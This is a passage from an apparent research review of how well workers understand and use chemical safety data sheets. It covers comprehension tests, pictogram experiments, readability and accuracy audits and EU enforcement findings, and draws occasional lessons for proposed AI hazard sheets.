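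In a US dissertation, *Factors Affecting Comprehensibility of the Globally Harmonized System of Chemicals*, Miller (2020) reported an online survey of people who had worked with chemicals. The average score was 71%, but it covers labels, pictograms and sheets together, so it can't be compared with the earlier results for sheets alone. Of the 818 people who responded, 422 completed the survey, and those who gave up may well have found it harder. About 83% of those who finished had attended college.

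People with more work experience and more exposure to chemicals scored higher in Miller's survey. Training, which the data sheet system relies on, did not predict how well people understood labels and sheets. But Miller admitted only people who had received chemical safety training, so the survey could compare only different kinds of training, and it did not measure their quality.

In the dissertation, people trained to read data sheets did slightly worse at finding safety information. Miller marks the difference as statistically significant, but the confidence interval in the same table includes zero, so it is unsafe to conclude that training did any harm.

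Few other studies have tested workers on the current sheet. Boelhouwer and colleagues used 16-section GHS sheets in an experiment on pictograms, but the readers were students and safety professionals. Ho (2024) assessed the sheets' readability and how well they suit their audience. Most of the worker studies described in *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* (Sathar and colleagues, 2016) are about labels and symbols. *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* (2023) tested 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran on 11 warning signs, only two of which met the American standard for comprehension.

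Symbols are quicker to test than a document several pages long, which may be why researchers prefer them. Studies of data sheets were already scarce in 2008, when Nicol and colleagues' *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* found only 24 eligible articles on all three subjects combined. The figure of two thirds therefore comes mainly from older sheets, many of them in layouts that American suppliers can no longer use. Nobody has shown whether workers understand the present sheet better or worse than the older ones.

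### The United Nations' own testing method

Annex 6 of the GHS, the United Nations' *Comprehensibility Testing Methodology* (2017), gives instructions for testing whether people understand GHS labels and sheets. A team at the University of Cape Town developed the method for an ILO working group, with particular attention to workers and consumers in developing countries.

It has 11 modules. The first is a focus group that checks whether the questions make sense in the local culture. Later modules test whether people can match a label to the right data sheet and find the chemical's name, its hazards and the protective clothing they need.

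Module 8 compares different ways of organising the information on a data sheet. It uses four measures of understanding:

- how the person interprets the health hazard information
- how understandable the person thinks it would be to others
- how well the person explains a hazard statement to somebody else
- what the person intends to do as a result

Researchers then check how closely the four measures agree. Someone who can repeat "may cause sensitisation by skin contact" but can't explain it to a colleague would do well on a simple retrieval test but badly on this one.

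The United Nations proposes tests that together cover most of what an open-book score does not measure. In Module 9, workers carry out a simulated task with a chemical while observers record whether they consult the label or sheet before and during the task, and whether they work safely. Some versions of the label have the word "Danger" or a larger skull and crossbones, so the researchers can see whether these change what people do. The same people would be retested after one month and after twelve months to find out what they remember.

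The method came too late to inform the original choice of 16 sections, which predates the harmonisation work. It could have influenced the GHS, but there is little sign that regulators used Module 8 or anything like it to compare layouts before they approved the system in 2002.

Sattler and colleagues wrote their 1997 review for OSHA to support the harmonisation work, and OSHA chaired the international group coordinating it. They warned that no one had established whether sheets following the ANSI recommendations were easier to understand than typical ones. They questioned an advisory committee's proposal that OSHA endorse the ANSI layout, and urged extensive testing of any new format on varied groups of workers. They also reported Phillips's results, in which the ANSI layout came last.

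The industry had tested some of the wording. In a 1993 study for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, 87 people, most of them experienced in the chemical industry, rated how well they understood 63 standard phrases. They rated nearly all the phrases between "understand mostly" and "understand completely". But these were self-ratings by people who averaged about 72 hours of health and safety training a year, and the study did not cover a whole data sheet.

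Countries have since used the Cape Town method, mainly to prepare for the GHS or check how well people understand it. Malaysia, Nigeria and Indonesia carried out such surveys, and Miller adapted a version from UNITAR. The Malaysian and American studies used shortened versions without the simulated task or later retests, so they did not measure whether anyone worked more safely.

An AI regulator could avoid repeating this sequence by testing draft headings before fixing them. A first trial could be as small as Phillips's, with 160 workers, three draft layouts, a group without a sheet and ten questions. It would detect only large differences between the layouts, but it would show which content readers miss. The chemical studies suggest looking first at harms that are delayed or described in technical language. A second trial could follow Module 9, with people doing a real task on the AI system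 while observers record whether they open the sheet.

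## Experiments on pictograms and section order

Phillips compared whole documents, so his trial could not show which features of a layout help or hinder readers. Other researchers studied one feature at a time, such as the symbols on a sheet, the order of its sections, or whether a fact also appears on the label.

### Adding pictograms to a data sheet

Boelhouwer and colleagues, working mainly at Auburn University in Alabama, wrote 16-section sheets for two chemicals, which they called Chemical A and Chemical B so that nobody could answer from memory. Each sheet came in two versions with identical wording. One was text only, and the other also had the GHS hazard pictograms in section 2 and pictures of protective equipment, such as gloves and goggles, in section 8. Each participant answered questions about both chemicals, using one sheet with pictograms and one without. The researchers randomised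 which chemical had the pictograms and which sheet came first.

The participants, 88 students and 45 members of professional safety societies, could consult the sheets while they answered. The society members got 86% of the material right, and the students got 67%, which is close to what industrial workers scored in earlier open-book tests. No workers took part, so the pictograms may affect them differently.

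| Questions about | Chemical A | Chemical B |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hazards, such as fire | Better with pictograms | Better with pictograms |
| Health effects | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Protective equipment | No significant difference | Better with pictograms |

For physical hazards, the published test statistics imply gains of roughly 0.6 standard deviations for Chemical A and 1.1 for Chemical B, which are substantial and unlikely to be due to chance. The result for protective equipment is less certain, because it appeared for only one chemical and the researchers ran many tests.

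Pictograms also seemed to make people respond faster, but this effect appeared only after the researchers removed nine outlying response times. Removing them was reasonable, since a long delay in an online survey may mean that someone left the computer, but a result that depends on the removal is weaker evidence.

For the nine yes-or-no questions, participants also reported whether they had consulted the sheet. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts for six of these questions.

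| Question | Correct, everyone | Correct, consulted the sheet | Correct, did not consult it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cause cancer? | 49% | 58% | 34% |
| Does it cause genetic defects? | 26% | 29% | 18% |
| Does it harm development or reproduction? | 50% | 54% | 42% |
| Is it flammable? | 61% | 68% | 47% |
| Does using it always require a respirator? | 59% | 69% | 42% |
| Can you throw it down the drain? | 79% | 85% | 72% |

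The average score over all nine questions was only 54%, and guessing would give about 50%. The sheets did not necessarily contain every answer, which may explain part of this. But the score on genetic defects was far below chance, so most readers seem to have misunderstood the hazard rather than guessed. The results show only how many answers were correct, so readers may have missed a real hazard or assumed one that wasn't there. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't be the whole reason, because the question explained that a mutagen may cause genetic defects.

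Participants consulted the sheet for only 61% of these answers, even though it was available and they knew they were being tested. Consulting it made no significant difference to answers about genetic and reproductive harm.

### Why the flame helps more than the health hazard symbol

Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest that pictograms helped with physical hazards because each of those symbols has one basic meaning. The flame covers ten GHS hazard classes, from flammable gases to organic peroxides, but it always means that the material can catch fire.

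The health hazard symbol is a human silhouette with a starburst on the chest. It may mean that a chemical causes cancer, genetic defects or infertility, damages organs, triggers breathing allergies, or can injure the lungs if it gets into them when swallowed. Someone who recognises the symbol knows that the chemical can do serious harm but can't tell from the symbol whether it causes cancer.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Health questions may just be harder, as they were for workers who read sheets without pictograms. A better test would be to give cancer its own symbol and check whether scores on the cancer question improve. If the explanation is right, a single "AI risk" symbol for harms ranging from privacy breaches to dangerous advice would do little to help readers tell them apart.

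### Whether people recognise the symbols

Researchers often judge symbols against one of two pass marks. ANSI, the American standards body, requires 85% of people to understand a symbol, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) requires 67%.

The Malaysian employees whom Ta and colleagues interviewed also explained each of the nine GHS pictograms in their own words. *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* used an easier task with the hospital cleaners in Tehran. The cleaners saw each sign with its meaning printed beside it and chose "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I do not know", so their scores reflect familiarity with the signs more than an ability to interpret them unaided.

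| Symbol | Meaning | Malaysian employees | Tehran cleaners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | Flammable | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| Skull and crossbones | Acutely toxic | 94.7% | 77.9% |
| Dead tree and fish | Harmful to the environment | 78.0% | 88.2% |
| Corrosion | Corrosive | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Silhouette with starburst | Serious health hazard | 76.0% | 67.6% |
| Exclamation mark | Harmful or irritant | 73.3% | 25.0% |
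| Exploding bomb | Explosive | 69.3% | 70.6% |
| Flame over circle | Oxidising | 28.0% | 51.5% |
| Gas cylinder | Gas under pressure | 27.3% | 38.2% |

Only two symbols in each group reached 85%. Seven of the nine passed the ISO mark in Malaysia, and six did in Tehran.

Scores for the exclamation mark depend heavily on which answer researchers count as correct. In Malaysia the intended meaning was "harmful", which is easy to guess. The Tehran questionnaire used the much more specific "skin irritant". *Comparison of Health Complaints, Occupational Risks, and Occupational Health Practices*, a survey of 608 hospital staff, reports an even lower score for the irritant symbol, 7.9%. Of the staff surveyed, 88.3% knew the flammable symbol, but only 17.3% knew the symbol for oxidisers and 14.8% the one for gas under pressure.

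Scoring rules matter just as much. *Chemical Hazard Communication Comprehensibility in South Africa* (London, Dalvie and Rother, 2012) reported a 2003 survey of consumers and employees in which the skull scored 98% and the flame 93%, counting partly correct answers. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* gives stricter figures for the South African workers, with 81% for the skull and 61% for the flame. The flame passes the American standard at 93% but fails even the ISO standard at 61%. A regulator testing symbols for AI hazards would therefore have to define a correct answer before choosing a pass mark.

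Some wrong answers are more dangerous than others. In Malaysia, almost half of the respondents thought the oxidising symbol meant "flammable". An oxidiser can make other materials burn more fiercely, so a worker who made this mistake might keep the oxidiser away from sparks but store it beside a solvent. In the South African survey, at least 5% of people misread the symbols for corrosive chemicals and compressed gas in ways that could put them in danger, which are called critical confusions. The drum in the earlier example carries the corrosive symbol.

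Japan had not required pictograms before the GHS. *Results of Recognition Tests on Japanese Subjects of the Labels Presently Used* (Hara, Mori and colleagues, 2007) found that, without an explanation, fewer than 60% of answers were correct for the gas cylinder, corrosion, health hazard and environmental symbols. Many people also confused the flame with the flame over a circle, and the skull with the health hazard symbol.

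The skull, flame and exploding bomb date from an ILO scheme of the 1950s, and the skull and flame are among the best recognised symbols in most of these tests. The health hazard symbol and exclamation mark were new with the GHS. Age doesn't fully explain how well people recognise a symbol, because the gas cylinder and the flame over a circle were already used in transport and are still poorly understood. Their meanings are also hard to guess, since a picture of a cylinder doesn't show what is dangerous about it.

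Culture can also affect what people think a pictogram means. Rother showed 115 South African farm workers ten pesticide pictograms, and only "wear gloves" got more than 50% correct answers. The workers drew on their own surroundings to interpret the pictures. Rother argued that the results cast doubt on the GHS symbols, which nobody had piloted before governments adopted the system.

Training can help, although the evidence is uneven. In a 2003 American experiment by Lesch, participants learned each symbol's name and a sentence explaining it, and then heard a relevant accident scenario. Afterwards, people aged 18 to 35 got 88% right and those aged 50 to 67 got 68%. In Lesch's similar 2008 study, training again helped, but both age groups still scored below 45%.

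### Labels with and without pictograms

Boelhouwer and colleagues included workers in their second experiment, which used labels for 12 chemicals. All the labels had the word "Danger". Each person saw three labels with both hazard pictograms and equipment pictures, three with only hazard pictograms, three with only equipment pictures and three with text alone.

The 128 participants were 55 engineering students, 52 experts and 21 workers. About half of the students and experts had to answer from memory after reading each label. All the workers kept the label in view because there were too few of them to split into two groups.

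With the label in view, students scored 89%, workers 91% and experts 92%. From memory, students scored 80% and experts 81%. The experts' large advantage on data sheets almost disappeared with labels, which suggests that finding information on a label takes little specialist knowledge. The scores are somewhat inflated, though, because everyone received full marks for a question if the label gave no guidance on its topic, such as protective equipment. The questions also differed from those in the first experiment, so the results do not show how much easier labels are than sheets.

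Equipment pictures improved scores when people could see the label, while hazard pictograms improved them when people answered from memory. The second result fits Young and Wogalter's (1990) finding that a picture next to a written warning can help readers recall the words. In Malaysia, too, people recalled the pictogram more often than any other part of the label (86%, compared with 53% for the hazard information).

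After reading each label, participants rated the danger on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.2 with hazard pictograms and 5.4 without, although the researchers had expected the pictograms to raise it. Equipment pictures raised the average from 5.1 to 5.4. Both differences are statistically significant but small.

People may have given the lower rating because they read less of the alarming text when symbols appeared beside it. Boelhouwer's team did not test this explanation, and earlier studies of symbols had mixed results. Friedmann found in 1988 that adding a symbol to the written warning made products seem more dangerous, while Wilkinson and colleagues found no such effect among pesticide users in 1997. Boelhouwer's team also did not observe whether anyone put on gloves, so a change in the rating may not mean a change in behaviour.

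### Putting a fact on the label

Where information appears may matter more than the label's format. In an experiment published in 1998, Lehto showed engineering students at Purdue University a 15-minute video on chemical safety and labels and then gave them a questionnaire. They answered faster and more accurately when the information was on the label than when it was only in the data sheet, but the label's format made little difference.

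Lehto also found a correlation of 0.71 between how well people understood labels and how easily they found the information, so the two measures share about half of their variation (0.71² ≈ 0.50). The correlation doesn't prove that easier searching causes better understanding, since someone who already understands the subject will also know what to look for.

Moving everything to the label would defeat the purpose. O'Connor and Lirtzman reported in 1984 that people took longer to answer a question about one item when a label had more hazard statements. A fact is easier to find on the label than in the sheet, but each one added makes the others on the label harder to find. For an AI system, the equivalent of the label might be a short notice on the screen where people use the system. The notice should hold the few facts they need while working, and the hazard sheet should hold the rest.

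### Which section should come first

Smith-Jackson and Wogalter published studies in 1998 and 2007 on the order in which readers want the sections of a data sheet. The second study involved college students, homemakers and firefighters. Participants gave the highest priority to information on health effects and wanted it placed more prominently.

By contrast, OSHA's *Recommended Format for Material Safety Data Sheets (MSDSs)*, which endorsed the older ANSI layout, gave chemical composition and first aid as examples of what concerns workers most. OSHA later adopted the GHS order, which puts hazards before composition. Boelhouwer and colleagues describe this change as incorporating readers' preference for health effects, but it does so only partly, because the detailed account of health effects is still in section 11.

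These studies are weak evidence that the new order works better. Readers may prefer an order that doesn't help them find answers faster, and workers in earlier tests were satisfied with sheets that they only partly understood. Of the three groups in the 2007 study, firefighters are the most likely to use data sheets in their jobs, and they need different information from someone who handles the same solvent every day. To test the order directly, researchers could arrange the sections of one sheet in different orders, give each version to a different group of workers and time their answers.

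Moving sections also doesn't shorten the document. In Ta and colleagues' matching task, only 34% to 44% of people could supply the right information from the correct sheet, depending on the topic. When asked how to improve the sheets, 34.4% of respondents suggested more symbols and fewer words, and 33.3% suggested highlighting or briefly listing the main points. Ta and colleagues preferred the second idea, because a worker can't learn which respirator to wear from a skull and crossbones.

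### Summaries and chatbots

A plain-language summary could provide the short list of points that these respondents wanted. A chatbot could go further and answer a worker's own question from the sheet. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 testing whether either helps workers understand a data sheet. The closest studies test whether language models can accurately extract information from the sheets, which a chatbot would have to do before explaining anything.

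*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (Grill, Bayer and Berlinger, 2026) tested four models on ten sheets from manufacturers including BASF and Merck. The models had to fill in fields such as first-aid steps, exposure limits and ingredients. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 84% of the fields right when prompted to work through intermediate steps. It missed 14% of the information in the sheets and filled in 11% of the fields that should have been empty. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

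In a larger test, GPT-4o extracted data from 462 sheets for a chemical inventory with an average accuracy of 83% (Pekel, Kalkman and colleagues, 2025, *Implementing generative pretrained transformer models for text recognition tasks*). The paper reports 89% accuracy for hazard statements, but its counts, 377 matches out of 462, come to 82%. Some mismatches may be harmless differences in wording. For comparison, the paper cites a study in which people copying data from sheets by hand made errors in 5% to 10% of cases.

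*ChEmREF* (2025) is closer to a test of a chatbot, because it asked language models for safety advice in chemical emergencies. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the advice against the official emergency response guide. But the models did not answer from data sheets, and the grades do not show whether a worker could follow the advice.

The 84% accuracy isn't directly comparable with the two thirds that workers typically score with a sheet in front of them, because the figures measure different things. The errors may also have different consequences. A worker who can't find which gloves to wear may ask a supervisor, but has no obvious reason to ask if a chatbot invents a glove material. A useful trial would randomly give workers the full sheet, a one-page summary or a chatbot, and would include questions that the sheet doesn't answer to see whether the workers notice.

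## Audits of reading level and accuracy

Comprehension tests don't detect mistakes in the sheets, because a worker who correctly repeats a mistake gets full marks. To find the mistakes, researchers have to audit the sheets themselves. Some audits estimate how hard the sheets are to read. Others check the contents against reference works, the law or another document from the same supplier.

### Reading grades

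*Safety Data Sheets as a Hazard Communication Tool* (Ho and Tenkate, 2024) assessed 45 sheets from 45 manufacturers, picked at random from a Canadian database. All dated from 2019 or later, so they should have followed the 16-section format that Canada adopted in 2015. An online calculator applied four formulas to each sheet to estimate its reading grade, the number of years of schooling needed to understand it.

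The sheets' mean reading grade levels were 9.6 (Flesch-Kincaid), 10.7 (SMOG), 11.0 (Gunning Fog) and 13.7 (Coleman-Liau). Grades 6 to 8 are considered minimally acceptable for readers with low literacy, so the sheets were too hard for them by every formula.

The formulas combine the length of sentences with the length of words. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, for example, is:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

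"Causes severe skin burns and eye damage" has seven words and ten syllables, which gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 4.0. "May cause sensitisation by skin contact" is one word shorter but has a grade of 8.4 because "sensitisation" has five syllables. Many workers probably don't know that word, so the higher grade reflects a real difficulty. But the formula treats "chronic" and "garden" as equally hard because both have two syllables, even though many workers in Kolp's comprehension test could not tell chronic effects from acute ones.

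Tables and fragments cause a different problem, because the software has to detect where each sentence ends. A table with ten five-word entries, averaging two syllables per word, gets a grade of 10.0 if the software counts each entry as a sentence. If the software finds no full stops and counts all 50 words as one sentence, the same table gets a grade of 27.5.

Ho and Tenkate therefore also scored sections 4 to 7 separately, because these give instructions in complete sentences. Each row below shows the range across the four formulas.

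| Section | Mean reading grades |
|---|---|
| 4. First-aid measures | 8.9 to 12.1 |
| 5. Fire-fighting measures | 10.7 to 15.3 |
| 6. Accidental release measures | 10.9 to 15.4 |
| 7. Handling and storage | 9.0 to 13.2 |

These grades are no lower overall than those for whole sheets, so tables and fragments can't be the main reason for the high scores. First aid, which an untrained person is supposed to be able to follow, is the easiest of the four sections but is still above grade 8. The formulas disagree by three to five grades on the same text, so a rule that capped the reading grade of an AI hazard sheet would have to name the formula.

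Ho and Tenkate cite an estimate that only 19.5% of working-age Canadians have the literacy needed to understand a data sheet. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the tests in which workers understood about two thirds of a sheet, unless it refers to understanding the whole sheet.

### Suitability scores

Ho and Tenkate also used the Suitability Assessment of Materials, a 22-item checklist designed for patient leaflets. Raters give each item two points for "superior", one for "adequate" and none for "not suitable", and leave out items that do not apply. If five items do not apply, the maximum is 34 points, and a sheet with 10 points scores 29%. A score below 40% means people with low literacy would not understand the material, and a score of 70% or more means all of them would.

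The average score was 30.2%. Of the 45 sheets, 39 (87%) were "not suitable", six were "adequate" and none was "superior".

Some of these low marks were unavoidable. Every sheet got zero for scope because it addressed more than one audience, and a supplier who followed the law could hardly have done otherwise. Every sheet also got zero for topics because it mostly gave facts instead of describing what to do. Ho and Tenkate therefore wrote a modified checklist with items specific to data sheets. The average score rose to 38%, and the share of unsuitable sheets fell to 51%.

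That average is only two points below the threshold for "adequate". The two authors did all the rating themselves and settled disagreements by consensus, so slightly more generous raters could have reached a different verdict. The ratings for individual items are more useful than the total:

| Item | Superior | Adequate | Not suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typography | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Headings that guide the reader | 98% | 2% | 0% |
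| Subheadings that break up the text | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| Vocabulary | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Writing style | 4% | 29% | 67% |

Suppliers did well on the headings, which the law prescribes word for word, but badly on vocabulary and style, which are mostly up to them. AI hazard sheets with fixed headings would probably show the same pattern unless the regulator also supplied standard phrases for the advice under each heading.

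The modified checklist also covered whether the sections of a sheet agree with each other. In 56% of sheets, the first-aid instructions did not properly address the hazards in section 2, and in 49% the advice on protective equipment did not. Health Canada, the federal health department, found the first-aid problem in only about 17% of the 188 sheets it audited. Much of the gap may be because Health Canada was looking for breaches of the law, while Ho and Tenkate were looking for anything that might confuse a reader.

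### Checking sheets against reference works

In the early 1990s OSHA commissioned an audit of the accuracy of safety data sheets, which Kolp (1995) published. An occupational physician and an industrial hygienist compared 150 sheets with standard references.

| Area | Sheets judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Health effects | 37% |
| First aid | 76% |
| Protective equipment | 47% |
| Exposure limits | 47% |
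| All four areas | 11% |

The 11% figure is strict because a single incomplete entry fails a sheet. The reviewers judged only 10% of sheets inaccurate overall, and 51% accurate or a mixture of accurate and partly accurate. If errors in the four areas were independent, only about 6% of sheets would have passed all four (0.37 × 0.76 × 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.06). The higher actual figure suggests that some suppliers were consistently more careful than others.

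The reviewers started from the ingredients named on the sheet, so they could not have noticed one that the supplier had left out. Only a laboratory analysis would reveal such an omission.

First aid was the best of the four areas, but it did much worse in a stricter audit. In 1999, researchers working for OSHA compared the first-aid advice on 56 sheets for seven chemicals with established references, and found at least minor inaccuracies in nearly all of the sheets. Many recommended making the patient vomit when this could do harm, and many did not say whether symptoms might be delayed. The researchers also surveyed four poison control centres, which generally used the sheets only to look up hazardous ingredients and often found even that information incomplete.

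Omissions can be more dangerous than vague advice, because readers have no reason to suspect them. In a study summarised by OSHA, researchers examined 678 sheets for lead and ethylene glycol ethers, which can harm fertility and unborn children. Of these, 421 (62%) did not mention effects on the reproductive system, so a pregnant worker who read one carefully would not have learned of the risk.

Auditors do not always agree on what counts as an omission. Another study examined sheets from 30 manufacturers of toluene diisocyanate, a chemical known to cause asthma. Half of the sheets listed asthma as a possible effect, and one did not mention the lungs or breathing. Others used phrases such as "allergic respiratory sensitization", which the researchers thought might not make the risk of asthma clear. OSHA replied that its standard defines the hazard as respiratory sensitization, so it would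 accept either term.

OSHA was right about the law, but its reply does not address the researchers' concern, which was whether a reader would realise that the chemical can cause asthma. Workers have particular trouble with technical descriptions of health effects. The hazard statement since adopted in the GHS for respiratory sensitisers largely meets this concern because it names asthma: "May cause allergy or asthma symptoms or breathing difficulties if inhaled".

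OSHA also objected that these studies were small, often old, and anecdotal. A larger check came in December 2022 from the BlueGreen Alliance, a partnership of unions and environmental groups, and Clearya, which makes an app that warns shoppers about unsafe ingredients. They used software to screen 655 sheets for 34 chemicals. According to the BlueGreen Alliance's *Obstructing the Right to Know*, 30% of the sheets had inaccurate hazard warnings. Of 512 sheets for products containing a carcinogen, 15% did not report this in the hazards section. One sheet for vinyl chloride, a known human carcinogen, warned of irritation but not of cancer, according to Chemical Processing's *Safety Data Sheets Come Up Short* (2023).

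Both organisations campaign on chemical safety and described the findings as preliminary. But they chose the chemicals from a list on which at least three authorities agreed about each hazard, so a supplier would struggle to defend omitting one. This choice also means the 30% figure can't be applied to data sheets in general.

Software can check thousands of safety data sheets against official lists of carcinogens. A regulator would need an independent list of which AI systems have which hazards to check AI hazard sheets the same way.

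### Have the sheets improved since the GHS?

The 2012 US rule brought in standard hazard statements and the 16-section layout. Twelve of the sections are mandatory, because OSHA's standard does not regulate the four on ecology, disposal, transport and other regulations. In *An evaluation of engineered nanomaterial safety data sheets*, Hodson, Eastlake and Herbers collected 86 sheets to see whether the rule had helped. The sheets covered engineered nanomaterials, whose tiny particles can be more hazardous than the same material in bulk. They discarded 19 sheets that had no date. Suppliers had dated the other 67 in 2012 or later.

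The team scored 11 sections of each sheet from 2 to 4, so totals could range from 22 to 44. They rated 28% of the sheets excellent, 36% good and 36% unreliable. The scale is fairly strict, since a sheet that scored 3 in every section would total 33 and count as unreliable.

For a comparison with older sheets, they used four questions from an earlier audit by some of the same researchers. These asked whether the sheet:

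- gave the particle size in numbers
- gave an exposure limit for the bulk material and said whether it would protect against the nanomaterial
- included toxicological information specific to nanomaterials
- recommended protective measures

The earlier audit found that 17 to 33% of sheets from 2007 to 2011 provided sufficient information. Only 3% of the newer sheets were satisfactory.

The apparent decline is weak evidence that the new rule made sheets worse, because the two samples contained different products. Suppliers also had until June 2015 to comply, so some newer sheets may have followed the old rule. OSHA does not require suppliers to test their chemicals, so a lawful sheet could fail the toxicology question. The results do show that a standard format did not make suppliers provide information they already had. Only 10 of the 67 sheets gave the particle size, while another 16 suppliers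 published it in a separate technical specification. Of 13 sheets for carbon nanotubes or nanofibres, only three gave the exposure limit recommended by the US government's workplace safety research institute.

Hodson and colleagues also describe an audit by Nayar's team of 200 sheets used in the aerospace industry. The team found no statistically significant difference between sheets from before and after 2010. The information on health hazards was good or acceptable in 58% of the sheets. This audit is also a poor test of the US rule, since it divided the sheets at 2010, two years before the rule appeared.

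National inspectors in Europe have repeatedly checked safety data sheets against EU law over a longer period, in joint projects that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) coordinates.

| Project | When | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| CLEEN, an earlier network of inspectorates | About 2004 | 48% |
| REF-2 | 2011–2012 | 52% |
| REF-6 | Reported in 2019 | 33% |
| REF-11 | 2023 | 35% |

In a podcast on REF-11, officials from ECHA and its enforcement forum said that compliance had improved, but warned that the projects had covered different requirements. It is also uncertain whether 52% is the share of companies with non-compliant sheets, as ECHA's *Preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance* reports, or the share of sheets, as the podcast says. The difference may be small, since about half of the 4,500 sheets in that project had defects. Compliance has probably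 improved somewhat since REF-2, but the last two projects show no further progress. REF-11's focus on requirements that had applied only since January 2023 may have raised its non-compliance rate.

REF-11 covered more than 2,500 sheets in 28 countries. Suppliers failed to provide a sheet in about 4% of cases, and 13% of sheets lacked some of the required elements or subsections. In 27% of sheets, inspectors considered the information in at least one section incorrect or implausible. Suppliers are therefore much better at sending a sheet with the right headings than at filling it in correctly. Common errors included wrong classifications and missing information on protective equipment. ECHA's head of harmonised enforcement said that inspectors had found the same faults decades earlier.

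### What inspectors found inside the sheets

ECHA's *Report on Improvement of Quality of SDS* (2019) covers 197 sheets that inspectors from 12 countries examined for missing or inadequate information. ECHA cautions that the sample may not represent the whole market.

| Information | Sheets with a problem |
|---|---|
| Uses the supplier advises against | 66% |
| Engineering controls, such as ventilation | 54% |
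| Protective equipment | 50% |
| National exposure limits | 45% |
| Emergency telephone number | 43% |
| Classification of mixtures | 39% |
| Precautions for safe handling | 37% |

Much of the advice was too general to follow. Suppliers told readers to use "adequate ventilation" without saying how many air changes an hour that meant, or to wear gloves without giving the material or thickness. An employer can't tell from such a sheet which gloves to buy, even though the supplier has filled in the section. Some sheets listed another country's exposure limits, apparently because someone had translated the text without replacing the national figures.

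Some of the problems may be less serious than they appear from the percentages. Inspectors marked 94% of sheets as deficient for giving no details of control banding, a simplified way of choosing protective measures, but most suppliers probably had not used it. The law is also ambiguous about when a supplier must list uses to avoid.

Concentration ranges can also make a correct classification look wrong. An inspector who calculates from the top of the range may get a more severe category than the true concentration gives. ECHA's working group recommends ranges whose upper end gives the same classification as the true concentration.

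Inspectors can also compare a data sheet with the company's notification to poison centres. EU companies must notify these centres of the composition and hazards of certain mixtures, so that doctors can identify a product after an accident. ECHA's *Enforcement of the notifications to the Poison Centres* (2026) covers inspections in 18 countries in the first half of 2025. Of 1,272 mixtures with a notification, 17% had a data sheet that did not match it. In 63% of those cases, the two documents differed on the ingredients.

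The comparison doesn't show which document was wrong. ECHA suggests that the documents differ because companies keep the information in separate systems and don't update them at the same time. An AI developer who described the same system in several documents would run a similar risk, particularly if the system changed often.

### Why errors persist and sheets get longer

The US rule sets no qualifications for people who write safety data sheets, so their expertise varies widely. According to OSHA, large manufacturers often employ teams of specialists. Smaller ones may hire a consultant or give the work to someone without the right background. There is no degree in the subject, and authors mostly learn on the job. Two American professional bodies now run a voluntary register of authors who have demonstrated competence.

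Requiring preparers to be qualified would probably help, but not enough, since the EU already requires a competent person to prepare the sheet and about a third of sheets still fail inspection. Company size may matter less than OSHA assumed. In the 2025 inspections, 59% of mixtures from small and medium-sized companies complied, compared with 58% from large ones, although these figures cover notifications and labels as well as data sheets.

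Software is another source of error. Many suppliers generate their sheets from templates, so a faulty template can put the same mistake into the sheets of every supplier who uses it. ECHA found that the templates did not always meet the legal requirements or leave room for advice on specific uses. Its working group told suppliers to put pressure on the software companies and not to rely on the software alone when classifying mixtures.

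Some gaps in the sheets are due to missing data, especially on long-term health effects and on mixtures. EU suppliers must give a reason for each gap, but inspectors found 30 sheets whose ecological information section was blank or said only "No data" or something similar, without a reason. Seven of these sheets covered mixtures with ingredients classified as hazardous to aquatic life, so the suppliers must have had some relevant information.

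The threat of lawsuits also makes American sheets longer, since leaving out a warning can be expensive and adding text costs almost nothing, even when the text is too vague to use. McClure reports industry experts' view that a two-page limit would not leave room for protection against liability, and quotes a personnel manager who had to copy five sets of 15-page sheets. But fear of lawsuits can't easily explain the missing reproductive warnings, since leaving out a known hazard makes a lawsuit more likely to succeed.

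Inspectors could correct these errors, but they have mostly looked for other problems. In fiscal year 2003, OSHA issued more than 7,000 citations under the Hazard Communication Standard, its second most cited rule. Penalties totaled about $1.3 million, an average of less than $200 per citation. OSHA acknowledged that most of these citations were not about the accuracy of the information. In 2004 it planned to give inspectors a list of essential phrases for selected chemicals, so they could spot a deficient sheet without evaluating the science themselves.

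In Europe, REF-11 inspectors mainly checked safety data sheets for completeness, making sure that the required information was present and no space was left blank. This check is quick and gives consistent results, but a supplier can pass much of it with a vague phrase such as "use adequate ventilation". The inspectors also assessed quality as a secondary aim.

Penalties are also light. For the 656 non-compliant mixtures in the 2025 poison centre project, inspectors gave written advice in 68% of cases and imposed fines in 5%. ECHA's *Enforcement project calls for improved safety information to protect workers* reports a similar pattern for an earlier project on exposure scenarios, where fines made up 4% of the measures taken. Advice may be the fastest way to correct a particular sheet, but it gives other suppliers little reason to check theirs before an inspection.

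A customer who depends on the sheet has a stronger reason to read it closely. In ECHA's podcast, Marko Sušnik of SMEunited, which represents small businesses, argued that a chemical with a bad data sheet is "basically broken" and that the buyer should complain to the supplier. Complaints could help correct obvious gaps, such as a sheet that doesn't name the glove material, but few buyers could detect a wrong classification.

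In the next EU project, inspectors will visit workplaces in 2027 to check both the safety advice in the sheets and whether employers are following it, according to *REF-15 will focus on enforcement* (Warmington, 2025). ECHA's enforcement forum plans to report the results in 2028.

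## Surveys and interviews on who uses the sheets

Unlike audits and comprehension tests, which start with a sheet already open, surveys and interviews can show how often people open one at work and whom they ask when they don't. There isn't much of this research. For their 2008 review, *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets*, Nicol and colleagues started with 280 articles and kept 24, only some of which covered awareness and use. They judged both to be suboptimal where researchers had studied them, and urged governments and regulators to rethink how suppliers write the sheets and how workplaces use them.

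### Workplaces without sheets

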